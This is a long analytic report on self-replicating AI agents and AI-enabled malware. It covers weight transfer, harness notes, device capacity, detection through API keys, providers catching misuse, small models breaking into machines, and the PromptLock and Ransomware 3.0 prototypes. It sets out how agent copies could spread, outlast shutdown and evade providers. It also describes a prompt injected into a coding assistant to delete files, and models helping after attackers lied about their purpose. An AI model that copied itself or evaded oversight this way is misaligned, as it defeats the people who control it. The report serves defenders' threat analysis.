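At 20 megabits a second, a 4 GB model takes 27 minutes to copy and a 13.5 GB model takes 90. The 119 GB file that the agent in Palisade's study copied would take about 13 hours, and GLM-5.2 at 16 bits would take almost a week. On a 1,000-megabit office network, 13.5 GB takes less than two minutes. Copying a small model between machines in one building is therefore easy, but copying it between homes is slow, especially because many home connections upload more slowly than they download.

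Defenders can look for such transfers and for unusual traffic between machines, TechRadar reports. But a large download is not suspicious in itself, at least on a PC. Chrome, for example, downloads its built-in model in full each time the model is updated, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Defenders would have to check where the file came from, or whether a device that normally receives data has started to send gigabytes of it.

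Disk space is rarely a problem on a PC, but it restricts agents that use a model already on the machine. Chrome's model occupies about 4 GB once installed, Android Authority reports, but the browser needs roughly 20 GB free to download it. Chrome removes the model if free space drops below 10 GB, according to Google's *The Prompt API*. This can happen mid-session, which would stop any agent that depended on the model.

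### Notes that survive a restart

When a machine restarts, the weights and the harness are still on its disk, but the context is gone because it was in working memory. Unless the harness has saved notes, the agent has to start over. If this happened halfway through the six-day job, the agent would lose three days of work. It would have to find the same passwords again, and it might well repeat approaches that had already failed. If the harness saves a note after every step, the agent loses at most one step and the time it takes to read the notes.

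Notes are useful even if the machine never restarts, because the context window fills up. In Fleshman and Lucas's experiment, the window held 9,216 tokens, too few for five steps of 2,000 tokens each. The agent could save intermediate results in a file, and in one version the harness also kept a checklist of finished and pending steps. The agent had to find a digital key hidden in an encrypted archive. It succeeded in 60% of trials with an open-ended goal and in 82% (41 of 50) with the checklist and a numbered plan. A person wrote the plan, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

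In one of Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model had to set itself up on new hardware, and each generation of copies passed its notes to the next. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The weights stayed the same, so the notes probably explain most of the gain. If so, deleting the notes would return later copies to a success rate of about 45%, even if defenders hadn't found every copy of the model.

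The agent's notes are also valuable evidence. An investigator can learn from them which machines the agent tried, which passwords it found and what it planned to do next. Few ordinary malicious programs leave such a full record. Encrypting the notes would protect them only partly, because the agent needs access to the key to read them after a restart. The model's weights are evidence too, since a file of several gigabytes is hard to overlook on a device that has no reason to hold a language model.

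### How many devices can run which models

There seems to be no full count of the devices that could run a model of a given size, but the games platform Steam surveys its users' hardware every month. In July 2026, 25.9% of the surveyed PCs had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. At least half of these PCs could therefore hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which fits in 8 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would fit in 16 GB with 2.5 GB to spare.

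HotHardware doubts that so many people own a 16 GB graphics card. The most common card sold with that much memory had a share of only 2.4%, including its 8 GB version. HotHardware suspects that the survey counts many machines whose graphics chip shares the computer's ordinary memory, and that it sometimes misreports ordinary memory as graphics memory. A machine with shared memory could still hold the model but would run it at laptop speed. Gamers also tend to own better hardware than schools or small offices, so the share of all PCs with 16 GB of graphics memory is presumably lower.

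The models that come with browsers and operating systems are smaller. Chrome measures the graphics chip's speed, then downloads a model with about 4 billion parameters, one with about 2 billion, or no model. Google requires 22 GB of free disk space and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with at least four processor cores. Microsoft is adding its own small model to its Edge browser, and Windows offers one on Copilot+ PCs, which have AI chips.

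Clark wrote in October 2025 that most computers had neither a built-in model nor a powerful chip to run one. The first half of that statement is weaker now that Chrome has downloaded a model to some devices. Sims, in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*, calls the number of these devices unknown but potentially significant. Sims also checked two Windows 11 computers that were a few years old, and neither qualified.

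Patel and Singh report that by 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Apple's model for the iPhone 15 Pro has about 3 billion parameters. Chrome's built-in model does not yet run on phones. Older and cheaper phones have less memory, and on any phone the model has to share memory with the operating system and other apps.

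Household devices are far weaker. The TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment had between 1 and 4 GB of memory, according to Centrum.cz, and Tom's Hardware calls 4 GB a relative luxury for such a box. A model of 1 or 2 billion parameters might fit on one, but a model near 27 billion has to be split across many boxes. Some newer security cameras and video-conferencing systems would make better hosts because they contain chips designed for small models.

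The number of hijacked devices is therefore a poor measure of how much computing they provide. A botnet of two million TV boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with 15 boxes sharing each copy. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the combined output would match that of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. An attacker who wanted computing power could more easily rent it. The botnet is more useful for giving an attacker a large number of places to work from.

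Better hardware will enlarge the pool of capable devices only slowly. The memory bandwidth of Apple's basic laptop chips rose from 100 GB/s in the M2 to 153 GB/s in the M5, an increase of about 50% over three generations. If models keep shrinking at the pace Puri found, an old laptop will gain more from next year's small models than from any change to its hardware.

### Heat, noise and power

A model running on someone else's computer may be noticeable, which doesn't matter to attackers who use their own. Patel and Singh put the power budget of a phone or laptop at roughly 1 to 10 watts. Sustained work uses all of it, which drains the battery, warms the case and makes the fan speed up. Devices without a fan slow down instead. Javat and Kazakov found that a fanless Apple laptop matched one with a fan in short bursts but fell behind on longer tasks.

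The owner may also notice that other programs run badly. Chrome's model took up about 3 of the 8 GB of graphics memory on Fleshman and Lucas's laptop. A 27-billion-parameter model would take up 13.5 of 16 GB, leaving little for a game. An agent could avoid this by working only while the owner is away, but a two-hour job might then take days.

All of these signs have innocent explanations, such as a software update or a video call, and people often ignore them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that hackers already use hijacked refrigerators and other appliances to mine Bitcoin. Mining is heavy, continuous computation, so a device can evidently run hot without its owner investigating. A company can at least check which of its graphics cards are busy overnight, but a few extra watts will not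 stand out on a home electricity bill.

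## What still depends on remote services

An attacker whose model runs on their own hardware no longer needs an AI company. But a break-in for profit also takes software, accounts, money, a way into the target, a channel for the stolen data and a way to collect payment. Most of these depend on a company or a machine that defenders can reach.

### What an operation needs from outside

| What the operation needs | With a remote model | With a local model |
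|---|---|---|
| A model | The provider handles every request and can refuse it | One download or copy, then nothing |
| Software | A harness and attack tools | The same, plus a program that runs the weights on that particular machine |
| Accounts | One for the model, and often others for servers or email | Often others for servers or email |
| Money | Payment for tokens and servers | Hardware and electricity, unless victims supply them |
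| A way into the target | Needed | Needed |
| A channel for stolen data | Needed | Needed |
| A way to be paid | Needed | Needed |

Running the model locally almost completely removes the first need, along with the account and the bill. Once someone has downloaded the weights, no company can take them back. The last three rows don't change. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) similarly says that models that copy themselves still need access to a device, the right permissions, computing power and a way to transfer data. Adding a model to malware doesn't reopen security holes that a device's owner has closed.

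A local model can also replace the attacker's instructions. Ordinary remote access malware waits for commands from a server the attacker controls, and defenders look for these servers and block them. A model on the victim's machine could make the decisions there, which, as You et al. point out, removes both a network connection and a chance to detect the malware. The stolen data still has to leave the machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that PROMPTSTEAL sent it to a server belonging to the attackers, while QUIETVAULT posted it in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub can delete such a repository no matter which model chose the files.

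Sabotage needs fewer remote services than theft or extortion. In July 2025 an attacker slipped a prompt into Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete the user's files and cloud storage. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* explains that the attack failed because the attacker had written the launch command incorrectly. This kind of attack doesn't require sending out data or collecting payment, so a local agent that carried it out would need nothing from outside after the break-in. Cutting off services therefore works better against thieves and extortionists than against people who only want to destroy things.

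### Malware that calls a remote model

Most known malware with an AI feature calls a model on someone else's servers. This requires an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account the provider should charge.

So far the model has seldom added much. Wiz, a cloud security company, examined four cases from the summer of 2025, including PROMPTSTEAL (which Ukraine's response team calls LAMEHUG). Wiz concluded that the attackers could have generated the code on their own computers, tested it and included it in the malware. Instead, models generated the code on each run, so it varied and sometimes failed, partly because the models refused. Wiz's analyst suspects that the attackers used AI for the novelty.

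Two other programs were still experiments. PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to rewrite its own code, could not yet break into anything. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE as malware that gets from Gemini the code it uses to download and run a second program. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, nobody had linked HONESTCUE to a campaign, and Google's researchers thought one person or a small group was testing it.

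PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, makes more use of its model. It runs a full agent loop, in which it sends Gemini a description of the screen, carries out the taps or swipes Gemini specifies, and then sends the next description. Screens differ between phones and apps, so a fixed script would probably do this job less well, and Wiz's objection is weaker here.

Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a more unusual design, which the security company Cisco Talos found that year. A Windows program called CLOSEDQUORUM sends the same question to four commercial models: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each picks the next step from a fixed menu, such as stealing data or making the malware survive a restart, and the program carries out the most popular choice. This replaces the attacker's control server, so defenders have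 no such server to block. But the copy that Talos examined had dummy keys and a dummy address for the stolen data, and Talos never saw it run from start to finish. The fixed menu also leaves the models little to decide, since a few lines of ordinary code could choose among three options without any provider.

### How keys and traffic give it away

Anyone who has a copy of such malware can usually find the key and the prompts inside it. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro) describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, that found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, but the search also found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware of this type. MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware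 on demand, and there is no evidence that anyone deployed it (Paganini, *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, 2025). Google found PROMPTFLUX similarly, by scanning VirusTotal for code that called Gemini (Axios, *AI-powered malware is here*, 2025).

The malware loses access to its model once the provider revokes the key. This seems to happen to almost every key that ends up on VirusTotal. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, tested 647 keys from files there and found that about 99.5% no longer worked. The three that still worked all came from recent uploads, which suggests that providers search the site for their own keys. But many of the files were old, so some keys may have expired instead. The result is also weak evidence about keys that were recently stolen from a developer's computer and never appeared in an uploaded file.

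Attackers can prepare for losing a key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the operators of PROMPTSPY could send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it. But this requires a control server, which defenders can block and which CLOSEDQUORUM was designed to avoid.

Network traffic is another clue. PROMPTSTEAL's model was hosted on Hugging Face, and the security company Splunk, in its *Analytics Story* on the malware, advises defenders to look for unexpected programs contacting that site, because such traffic is abnormal in most companies. It stands out less as more office software calls AI services. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes malware that contained no AI but disguised its control traffic as requests to a language model, evidently because someone thought AI traffic had become ordinary enough to hide in. The disguise was poor, since the requests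 lacked the fields that a real one must have.

These methods give a skewed picture of what attackers use because a search for API keys can miss local agents, which don't need them. The scarcity of known malware with a local model is so far only weak evidence that attackers avoid local models. Talos's search tool also looks for prompts, which a local agent might well contain, but the tool can only find an agent if it comes across a copy.

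### How often providers catch misuse

Providers publish the misuse they catch but seldom report what share of all misuse that is. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) quotes Steve Miller, who leads AI threat work at Google's intelligence group, as saying of attackers' attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards that "they are not always successful", but gives no figure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that the company disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but it could only describe cases it had found. Those cases also show that disruption can come late, since an activist hacker with stolen API keys, several financially motivated criminals and a state spy each kept up a campaign against multiple victims.

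An outside tester could measure the missing rate by running a known number of authorised attacks through ordinary accounts and recording how many the provider stopped and how soon. Speed may matter more than the number stopped, because the harm an attacker can do with a remote model grows with the number of attempts they can make before the provider closes the account.

Banning an account often only delays attackers, because they can replace it cheaply. In May 2026 Google described groups linked to China that had tried to automate registering premium accounts, or had pooled many accounts behind one connection. Pooling makes each account's share of the activity look small. Fishbein adds that some middlemen take cryptocurrency and open accounts for customers, so the provider can close the account but has no real name to pursue.

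Attackers can also get around refusals. In an exchange Google reported in 2025, a Chinese-linked attacker asked Gemini to look for weaknesses in a system the attacker had already entered. Gemini declined, but gave useful help after the attacker lied about the purpose.

A provider can learn about an attacker even when its model doesn't refuse a request. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the group's wider campaign. With a local model, the group would have got its answer without revealing anything to a provider. Local models therefore offer attackers privacy as well as a lack of refusals, and the privacy may matter most to those with the most to hide.

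### Agents that copy only their notes

An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights. It can copy its prompts, notes and harness to a new machine, then buy or steal access to a remote model. The term for such an agent, "personality self-replicator", dates from March 2026, but Britain's AI Security Institute had considered the possibility a year earlier.

OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, stores what is particular to an agent in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits are 270,000 times as large. An agent with access to its owner's hosting account could rent a server, install the harness from its public site, copy the files over and start a second agent. Each of these steps is routine, and the owner might even have asked for the copy. The copy becomes dangerous if nobody is watching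 it or if it supports itself by fraud.

Defenders would have several ways to stop such a population, but according to the March 2026 argument, each has a weakness. Hosting companies can shut down servers, but a copy that does nothing conspicuous may be hard to find. Model providers can refuse a copy's requests, but it can switch to another provider. Banks can block a card, but new cryptocurrency tokens are easy to create. Security researchers can look for flaws in the harness, but its developers will be fixing them. The copies that survive longest would also leave the most successors, each with slightly different files, so over time the population might get better at evading shutdown without anyone planning it. No one has yet observed this.

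On this argument, the agents would be like computer viruses, and the expected harm is scams, spam and wasted computing power rather than a catastrophe. Viruses can be hard to eradicate, however. Police forces from eight countries took down the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

An agent that carries its own weights has to copy gigabytes of data, which defenders may notice, and it needs hardware that can run the model. Once it is running, there is no central switch to turn it off, as AFP puts it in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), so someone has to clean or disconnect every machine. An agent that uses a remote model can run on almost any cheap server and improves whenever the provider upgrades the model. PROMPTFLUX already took advantage of this by always requesting the latest version of its Gemini model. But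 the provider sees each step such an agent takes, including any notes the harness sends.

Agents that rely on a provider's model are also vulnerable because their copies share files. If thousands of copies send nearly the same instructions, a provider that recognises one can search its logs for the rest and close their accounts on the same day. Agents that carry their own model weights don't have this common point of failure unless all the copies rely on the same security hole or download site.

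Copying an agent's files takes less than a second, so whether an agent with a remote model can spread depends mainly on access to the model. The population grows only if each copy starts more than one new copy, on average, before it loses its own access. Nobody has published how long copies take to find new accounts or how long providers take to close them, but suppose a copy needs five days to find the money or the stolen key for another. If providers close accounts after three days, each copy produces an average of 0.6 successors, and 100 copies become 60, then 36. If providers take ten days, each copy produces two and the population doubles every generation. Providers can therefore stop the growth without catching every copy, as long as they close accounts faster than the copies can find new ones.

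The March 2026 argument is that weight-carrying agents are more dangerous but further off, because it would be hard for frontier models to steal their own weights from a well-guarded company. That reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Air and colleagues have since shown that agents can break into machines and install such weights on them, so the two kinds of replicator may arrive closer together than the argument implies.

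### Whether an agent could pay its own way

To keep running, a self-supporting agent has to earn more than its computing costs. Sceptics argue that customers with better models would outbid it for computing power, but strictly speaking, it doesn't have to outbid anyone. The invented job from the hardware section has 100 steps of 2,000 written tokens each. If the model also reads 20,000 tokens at every step, and a provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the job costs $3. An agent that earns $4 from it can keep running, even if a company with a better model could have earned $40.

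Sceptics are probably right that agents would struggle to support themselves through honest work. If an agent can earn $4 from a job that costs $3 to do, so can anyone else who rents the same model, and they don't have to hide from hosting companies or explain who they are. Competition would push the price down towards $3. By March 2026 people had tried to let agents support themselves through gig work, prediction markets and newly issued cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts failed, and the reported successes are hard to distinguish from advertising.

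The argument is weaker for crime because law-abiding companies don't compete for ransoms, although other criminals do. It is weaker still when criminals steal computing power, because they don't pay for it. In one case reported by Google and carried by SecurityBrief US, an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and applied for a larger allowance of graphics hardware. The victim would have paid for all of it, but the cloud company had a chance to refuse the application.

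Stolen computing power still has a resale value. Google's report of November 2026 describes a trade in unauthorised access to high-performance models, known as LLMjacking, which is sold through underground proxy services (summarised in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). One marketplace sold access at 40–60% below the normal price, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. At that discount, the $3 job would cost between $1.20 and $1.80. Other thieves use the machines to make money directly. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* reports that intruders on the company's decoy model server installed a cryptocurrency miner that used up to half of the processor's capacity. An agent on stolen hardware has to be worth more to the person running it than the income from resale or mining.

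An agent without an owner doesn't face this choice. It only has to keep running, and it would have little competition for computing power on the cheapest devices. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. TechRadar describes a scenario in which a worm sells its model's output through a freelancing service to pay for its tokens. If buyers paid 30 cents per million tokens, the 15 boxes would earn one cent a day. That would buy about 2,000 written tokens from the $5 provider, enough for the writing in one step of the invented job but not the reading. Two million boxes would earn only about $1,350 a day, if buyers accepted text produced this slowly.

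The market argument therefore applies well to agents that pay for their computing power with legitimate income, but poorly to agents that steal it. Agents that steal computing power are limited by how long the owner or provider takes to notice.

### Skill against staying power

A remote model is more capable than a local model that fits on ordinary hardware, but an attacker can lose access to it at any moment. A local model is harder to take away, which matters more the longer an operation lasts. A two-hour job may be over before a provider reacts, so the attacker loses little by using the remote model. Malware that has to stay on a network for months, or an agent that is supposed to keep spreading, can't count on a single account. State-backed spies have run a campaign on a frontier model despite the risk of exposure, which suggests that some attackers put capability first.

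Many people who run open-weight models leave the server open to the internet without a password, and Fishbein cites surveys that found more than 175,000 such machines running the program Ollama. An attacker can send requests to one of them for free, and no AI company sees the traffic. An agent that uses such a server is local by the definition used here, because no provider controls the hardware, even though the model may be on another continent. The Toronto worm works in a similar way, using infected servers to run the model for weaker devices. Fishbein rates open servers as the most durable of five routes to a model, with middling capability, but each owner can cut off access to their server by setting a password.

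A large open-weight model on a rented server is another compromise. Billy Leonard of Google's intelligence group told Axios that his team is concerned about whether hackers who download open models can turn down the guardrails. If they can, they would have a capable model without refusals, and only the hosting company could cut them off.

A small local model might also do the routine work and consult a larger remote model when it gets stuck, so it would make few calls and depend only slightly on the remote service. Anthropic's researchers gave small models this option in their replication test, but according to Tom's Hardware, the models could not make meaningful use of the help.

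## What small models achieve on a single machine

Small models can carry out short, clearly described tasks on one computer, but they do badly when they have to work out the next step themselves. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, most of them published in 2026. In some tests the agent has to break into a machine, and in others it starts inside, so a model that scores 80% in one test isn't necessarily better than a model that scores 10% in another. None of the tests requires the agent to spread to other machines.

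### Breaking in

You et al., at the University of Virginia, had a model try to break into one deliberately weak machine. An ordinary scanner listed the machine's services (the programs that accept connections from the network), and the harness ranked them by how promising they looked. The model, which has 8 billion parameters and extra training in security, chose a tool and a command for each service. The harness blocked commands with obvious mistakes, ran the rest and returned the output. Each service was one task, and the researchers counted it as complete only if the agent showed that it was running commands on the target. In three runs of about four minutes each, the agent attempted 55 tasks and completed 6.

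The 55 tasks are weaker evidence than 55 separate tests would be, because each run went through much the same list of about 20 services. One of the two services that the agent got into every time gave full control to anyone who connected, and the harness had ranked it first. Teachers have used this family of practice machines since 2010, and many step-by-step solutions are online, so the model may have remembered the answers. There is no run of the harness alone to compare against, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed to the six successes.

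The agent succeeded where the scan pointed to a single obvious action. In the 49 runs that failed, it had to infer what to do, and it invented commands, used tools that didn't suit the service, started programs that waited for input it couldn't give, and mistook error messages for progress. After the harness flagged an approach as failed, the agent often tried the same command again in slightly different words. You and colleagues consider even this failure rate optimistic because a real machine would rarely have so many vulnerabilities. But they tested only one model, and another of the same size might do better.

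Security puzzles allow a broader test, because there are many of them and each has a definite answer. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) quantized two of Google's Gemma 4 models to 4 bits, so that each ran in less than 6 GB of memory, and tested them on puzzles from picoCTF, a competition created for high-school students. Players examine files and programs to find a hidden string of text. With one attempt per puzzle, the smaller model solved 14% and the larger one 23%. These scores are modest given that the puzzles were designed to be solvable, and an attacker can't assume that a stranger's computer can be broken into.

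A third kind of test, privilege escalation, gives the agent an ordinary user's account and asks it to gain the administrator's powers, which intruders often need to do after they get in. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reports that small open-weight models had completed only 8–16% of a standard set of these tasks in earlier work. With a better harness and some guidance, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters rose from 8% to 67%. Their main difficulty was finding the flaw rather than exploiting it.

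You et al. concluded nearly the opposite about their agent, which had a list of weak services but still couldn't exploit most of them. The two findings are probably compatible. A scan shows that a service is running and which version it is, but the agent still has to know or discover what is wrong with that version. In both tests, the model did best when it was told in advance where the flaw was.

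### Working on a machine after a break-in

Small models are better suited to the work an intruder does once inside, such as searching files for passwords, because it is more routine. Fleshman and Lucas, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and the chip maker NVIDIA, measured several of these skills in Chrome's built-in model before combining them in the archive task described earlier.

In a test on 500 source-code files, half of which contained a password or other secret, the model flagged 93% of the files with secrets. It also flagged many files that only looked as if they contained one, so 65% of the files it flagged had a secret. When the researchers replaced those decoys with ordinary library code, that share rose to 90%. The model also sorted 250 photographs of everyday objects into ten categories with 98% accuracy.

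The 90% figure would fall sharply on a real disk, where files with secrets are rare. If the second set was also half secrets, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless files. At that rate, on a hypothetical disk with 10,000 files, 20 of which contain secrets, the model would find about 19 of the 20 and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms. That would still usefully narrow the search for someone who would otherwise read every file. However, Fleshman and Lucas did not run existing software that searches for the typical patterns of passwords and keys on the same files.

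The model was also tested on 840 tool-use items from a standard benchmark. It filled in the details correctly 90% of the time when it had one tool, and picked and used the right tool 92% of the time when it had several. When no tool fitted the request, it made up a plausible-looking action a quarter of the time instead of declining. An agent that does this will tend to keep acting when it should stop and reconsider.

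This pattern recurred in the archive task, where the model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, decide which of five files held a digital key and copy that file. With an open-ended goal, it did the individual steps reliably but repeated unnecessary actions and failed to notice when it had found what it was looking for. With a written plan and a checklist, it failed in nine of 50 trials. In two of these it copied the wrong file. In the other seven it first misread the password, then got it right but reached the 20-step limit before finishing. An attacker could set a higher limit, so the 82% success rate may understate what the model can do with a plan.

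Other features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. The researchers built the test environment, supplied six suitable tools and put the key among only four other files. The plan also told the model where to find the password, which an attacker would seldom know about a stranger's machine. Fleshman and Lucas don't say how many trials had the open-ended goal, so it is hard to tell how precise the 60% success rate for those trials is.

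Much smaller models can do some of the programming that an intruder needs. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two narrow tasks: writing a program that lists all the files in a folder and its subfolders, and writing a backdoor, a program that lets someone connect to the machine later. The models wrote each program in Python, which is common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer there. For each setup, the researchers generated ten programs in each of ten runs, then executed them in isolation to check that they worked.

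None of the four models below 300 million parameters produced a working program from a plain request. The table shows how the other three did in Python. Each figure is the chance that at least one of five attempts worked.

| Model size | File listing, plain request | File listing, step-by-step description | Backdoor, plain request | Backdoor, step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
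| 500 million | 81% | 20% | 19% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | 72% | 99.8% | 5% | 43% |

A detailed description of each step helped the largest model greatly but made the two smaller models worse. Hortea and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions required more reasoning than the smaller models could manage. When the researchers also added worked examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 99% or more on both tasks in both languages.

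Even so, Hortea and colleagues judge that models of this size are not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malware. The tests checked only whether a program worked, not whether security software would detect it. The models also ran uncompressed on a data-centre graphics card. The largest would take up about 3 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than some household devices have in total. Nobody has checked whether a 4-bit version would perform as well.

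### PromptLock and Ransomware 3.0

PromptLock became the best-known example of malware that uses a small model, although no criminals were involved. ESET found it on VirusTotal in late August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand money to restore them. ESET (2025) reported versions for Windows and Linux, and a function for destroying data that seemed unfinished. The company already suspected that PromptLock was a prototype, but knew nothing about its origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

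On September 3, ESET added that academics had contacted it about a research prototype that closely resembled PromptLock. The academics were from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during its final tests. ESET stood by its claim to have found the first example of AI-powered ransomware. Criminals were already using AI for extortion by then, but the case in SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* relied on Anthropic's hosted Claude Code, not a small model.

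In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested their prototype with two open-weight models from OpenAI and compared the results. One model had 20 billion parameters and the other had 120 billion. The researchers prepared 30 collections of 200 to 500 files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and planted ten sensitive files in every collection. The harness contained written instructions instead of ready-made attack code. These instructions directed the model to write code that surveyed the machine, pick out the sensitive files, choose between stealing, encrypting and destroying them, and write a ransom note. After each piece of code ran, the log went back to the same model, which tried again if there was an error.

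| Stage | 20 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Files that the survey found | 98% | 98% |
| Planted sensitive files that the model recognised | 63% | 69% |
| Chosen files on which the attack code worked | 90% | 96% |
| Working encryption code that followed the cipher's specification | 1 of 8 | all |

The smaller model did nearly as well as the larger one except in encryption, where most of its programs contained small errors, such as putting the parts of a number in the wrong order. Raz and colleagues note that an attacker could usually adapt the decryption program to match, but in rare cases the files would be lost for good. Victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore their files. Ordinary ransomware carries encryption code that its makers have already tested, so in this respect the small model's programs were worse. All eight programs had run without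 an obvious failure, which shows that a model checking its own work can miss such errors.

The smaller model was more useful to an attacker in one respect. The larger model often refused to write code that read out the contents of the sensitive files, and it completed that step in only 10–40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model refused less often and completed the step in 90–100% of runs.

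A model might add most by recognising sensitive files, since a conventional program cannot judge what a file means to its owner. The test doesn't show whether it does. A simple keyword search would have caught some of the planted files, which had names such as "Family_SSN_List" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export", and Raz and colleagues did not compare the models with such a search. On the industrial controller, where the important files had less revealing names, the small model recognised only 38%. Choosing between stealing, encrypting and destroying was also easy. The researchers had decided in advance which suited each kind of machine, so three lines of ordinary code could have made the same choice.

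The prototype also confirms the hardware problem that sceptics raised about PromptLock. The 20-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB, while the simulated personal computer had 8 GB of memory and the other two machines had 4 GB each. The researchers ran the 120-billion-parameter model on a separate server with two data-centre graphics cards. An attacker using such a program on machines like these would therefore have to keep a connection open to a more powerful computer throughout the attack. The traffic was small, however, at less than 30 kilobytes a second in the run the researchers examined closely.

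Raz and colleagues began with the program already running on the victim's computer. They left out how it would get there, how it would hide or survive a restart, and how the attackers would negotiate and collect the ransom. A complete attack has many more steps than they tested, and the agent can fail at each added step.

### Why long tasks fail

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the whole job. The chance that it completes 20 steps is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the general formula:

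chance of success = pᵗ

Here p is the chance of getting one step right and t is the number of steps. The formula implies that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a job of ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
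| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Small improvements on single steps thus make a large difference on long jobs. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% reliability per step can handle jobs about five times as long. This is one reason to be careful with forecasts based on today's poor results, since a model could go from nearly useless to fairly reliable on a 20-step job without seeming much better at any one step.

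The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent of each other and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents break all three assumptions, so their success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Many become less accurate during a long run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and an agent that had made one error rarely recovered. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3 30B, a model near the upper end of the small range. It completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, but it completed 22% of them.

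An agent's earlier actions can make its later tasks harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) cites a test in which agents repaired a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% when each repair began from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. An intruder's agent also has to work with the results of its earlier actions, because a service it has crashed or an account it has locked stays that way.

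Other agents do much better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on chains of 20 linked software tasks. The model completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them one at a time. At that rate, the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of the chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arose because the scoring missed some early mistakes. The rest probably arose because a model that can handle the start of a chain can usually handle the end too. GPT-5.5 is a frontier model, so this result is weaker evidence about small models.

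*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the formula is a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It adds that long runs tend to either end well or fail completely. The formula is probably somewhat optimistic for small local agents, because small models seem particularly bad at recovering from mistakes.

Recovery matters because it raises p, the chance that each step succeeds. Suppose the harness in the 20-step example catches half of the agent's mistakes, undoes the damage and lets the agent retry the step once with the same 95% chance of success. The success rate for the whole job rises from 36% to 59%, or to 95% if the harness catches every mistake. But retrying helps only if the model can avoid repeating its mistake. In the Virginia case, the model kept repeating its failures even though the harness was good at detecting them.

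### What plans, harnesses and retries recover

Several of these studies tested the same model with and without some kind of help. The table shows their results, along with those of a test of specialised training from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026).

| Study and model | Task | Without the help | With it | The help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordio and Lotto, larger Gemma 4 model | Security puzzles | 25% | 41% | Four more attempts |
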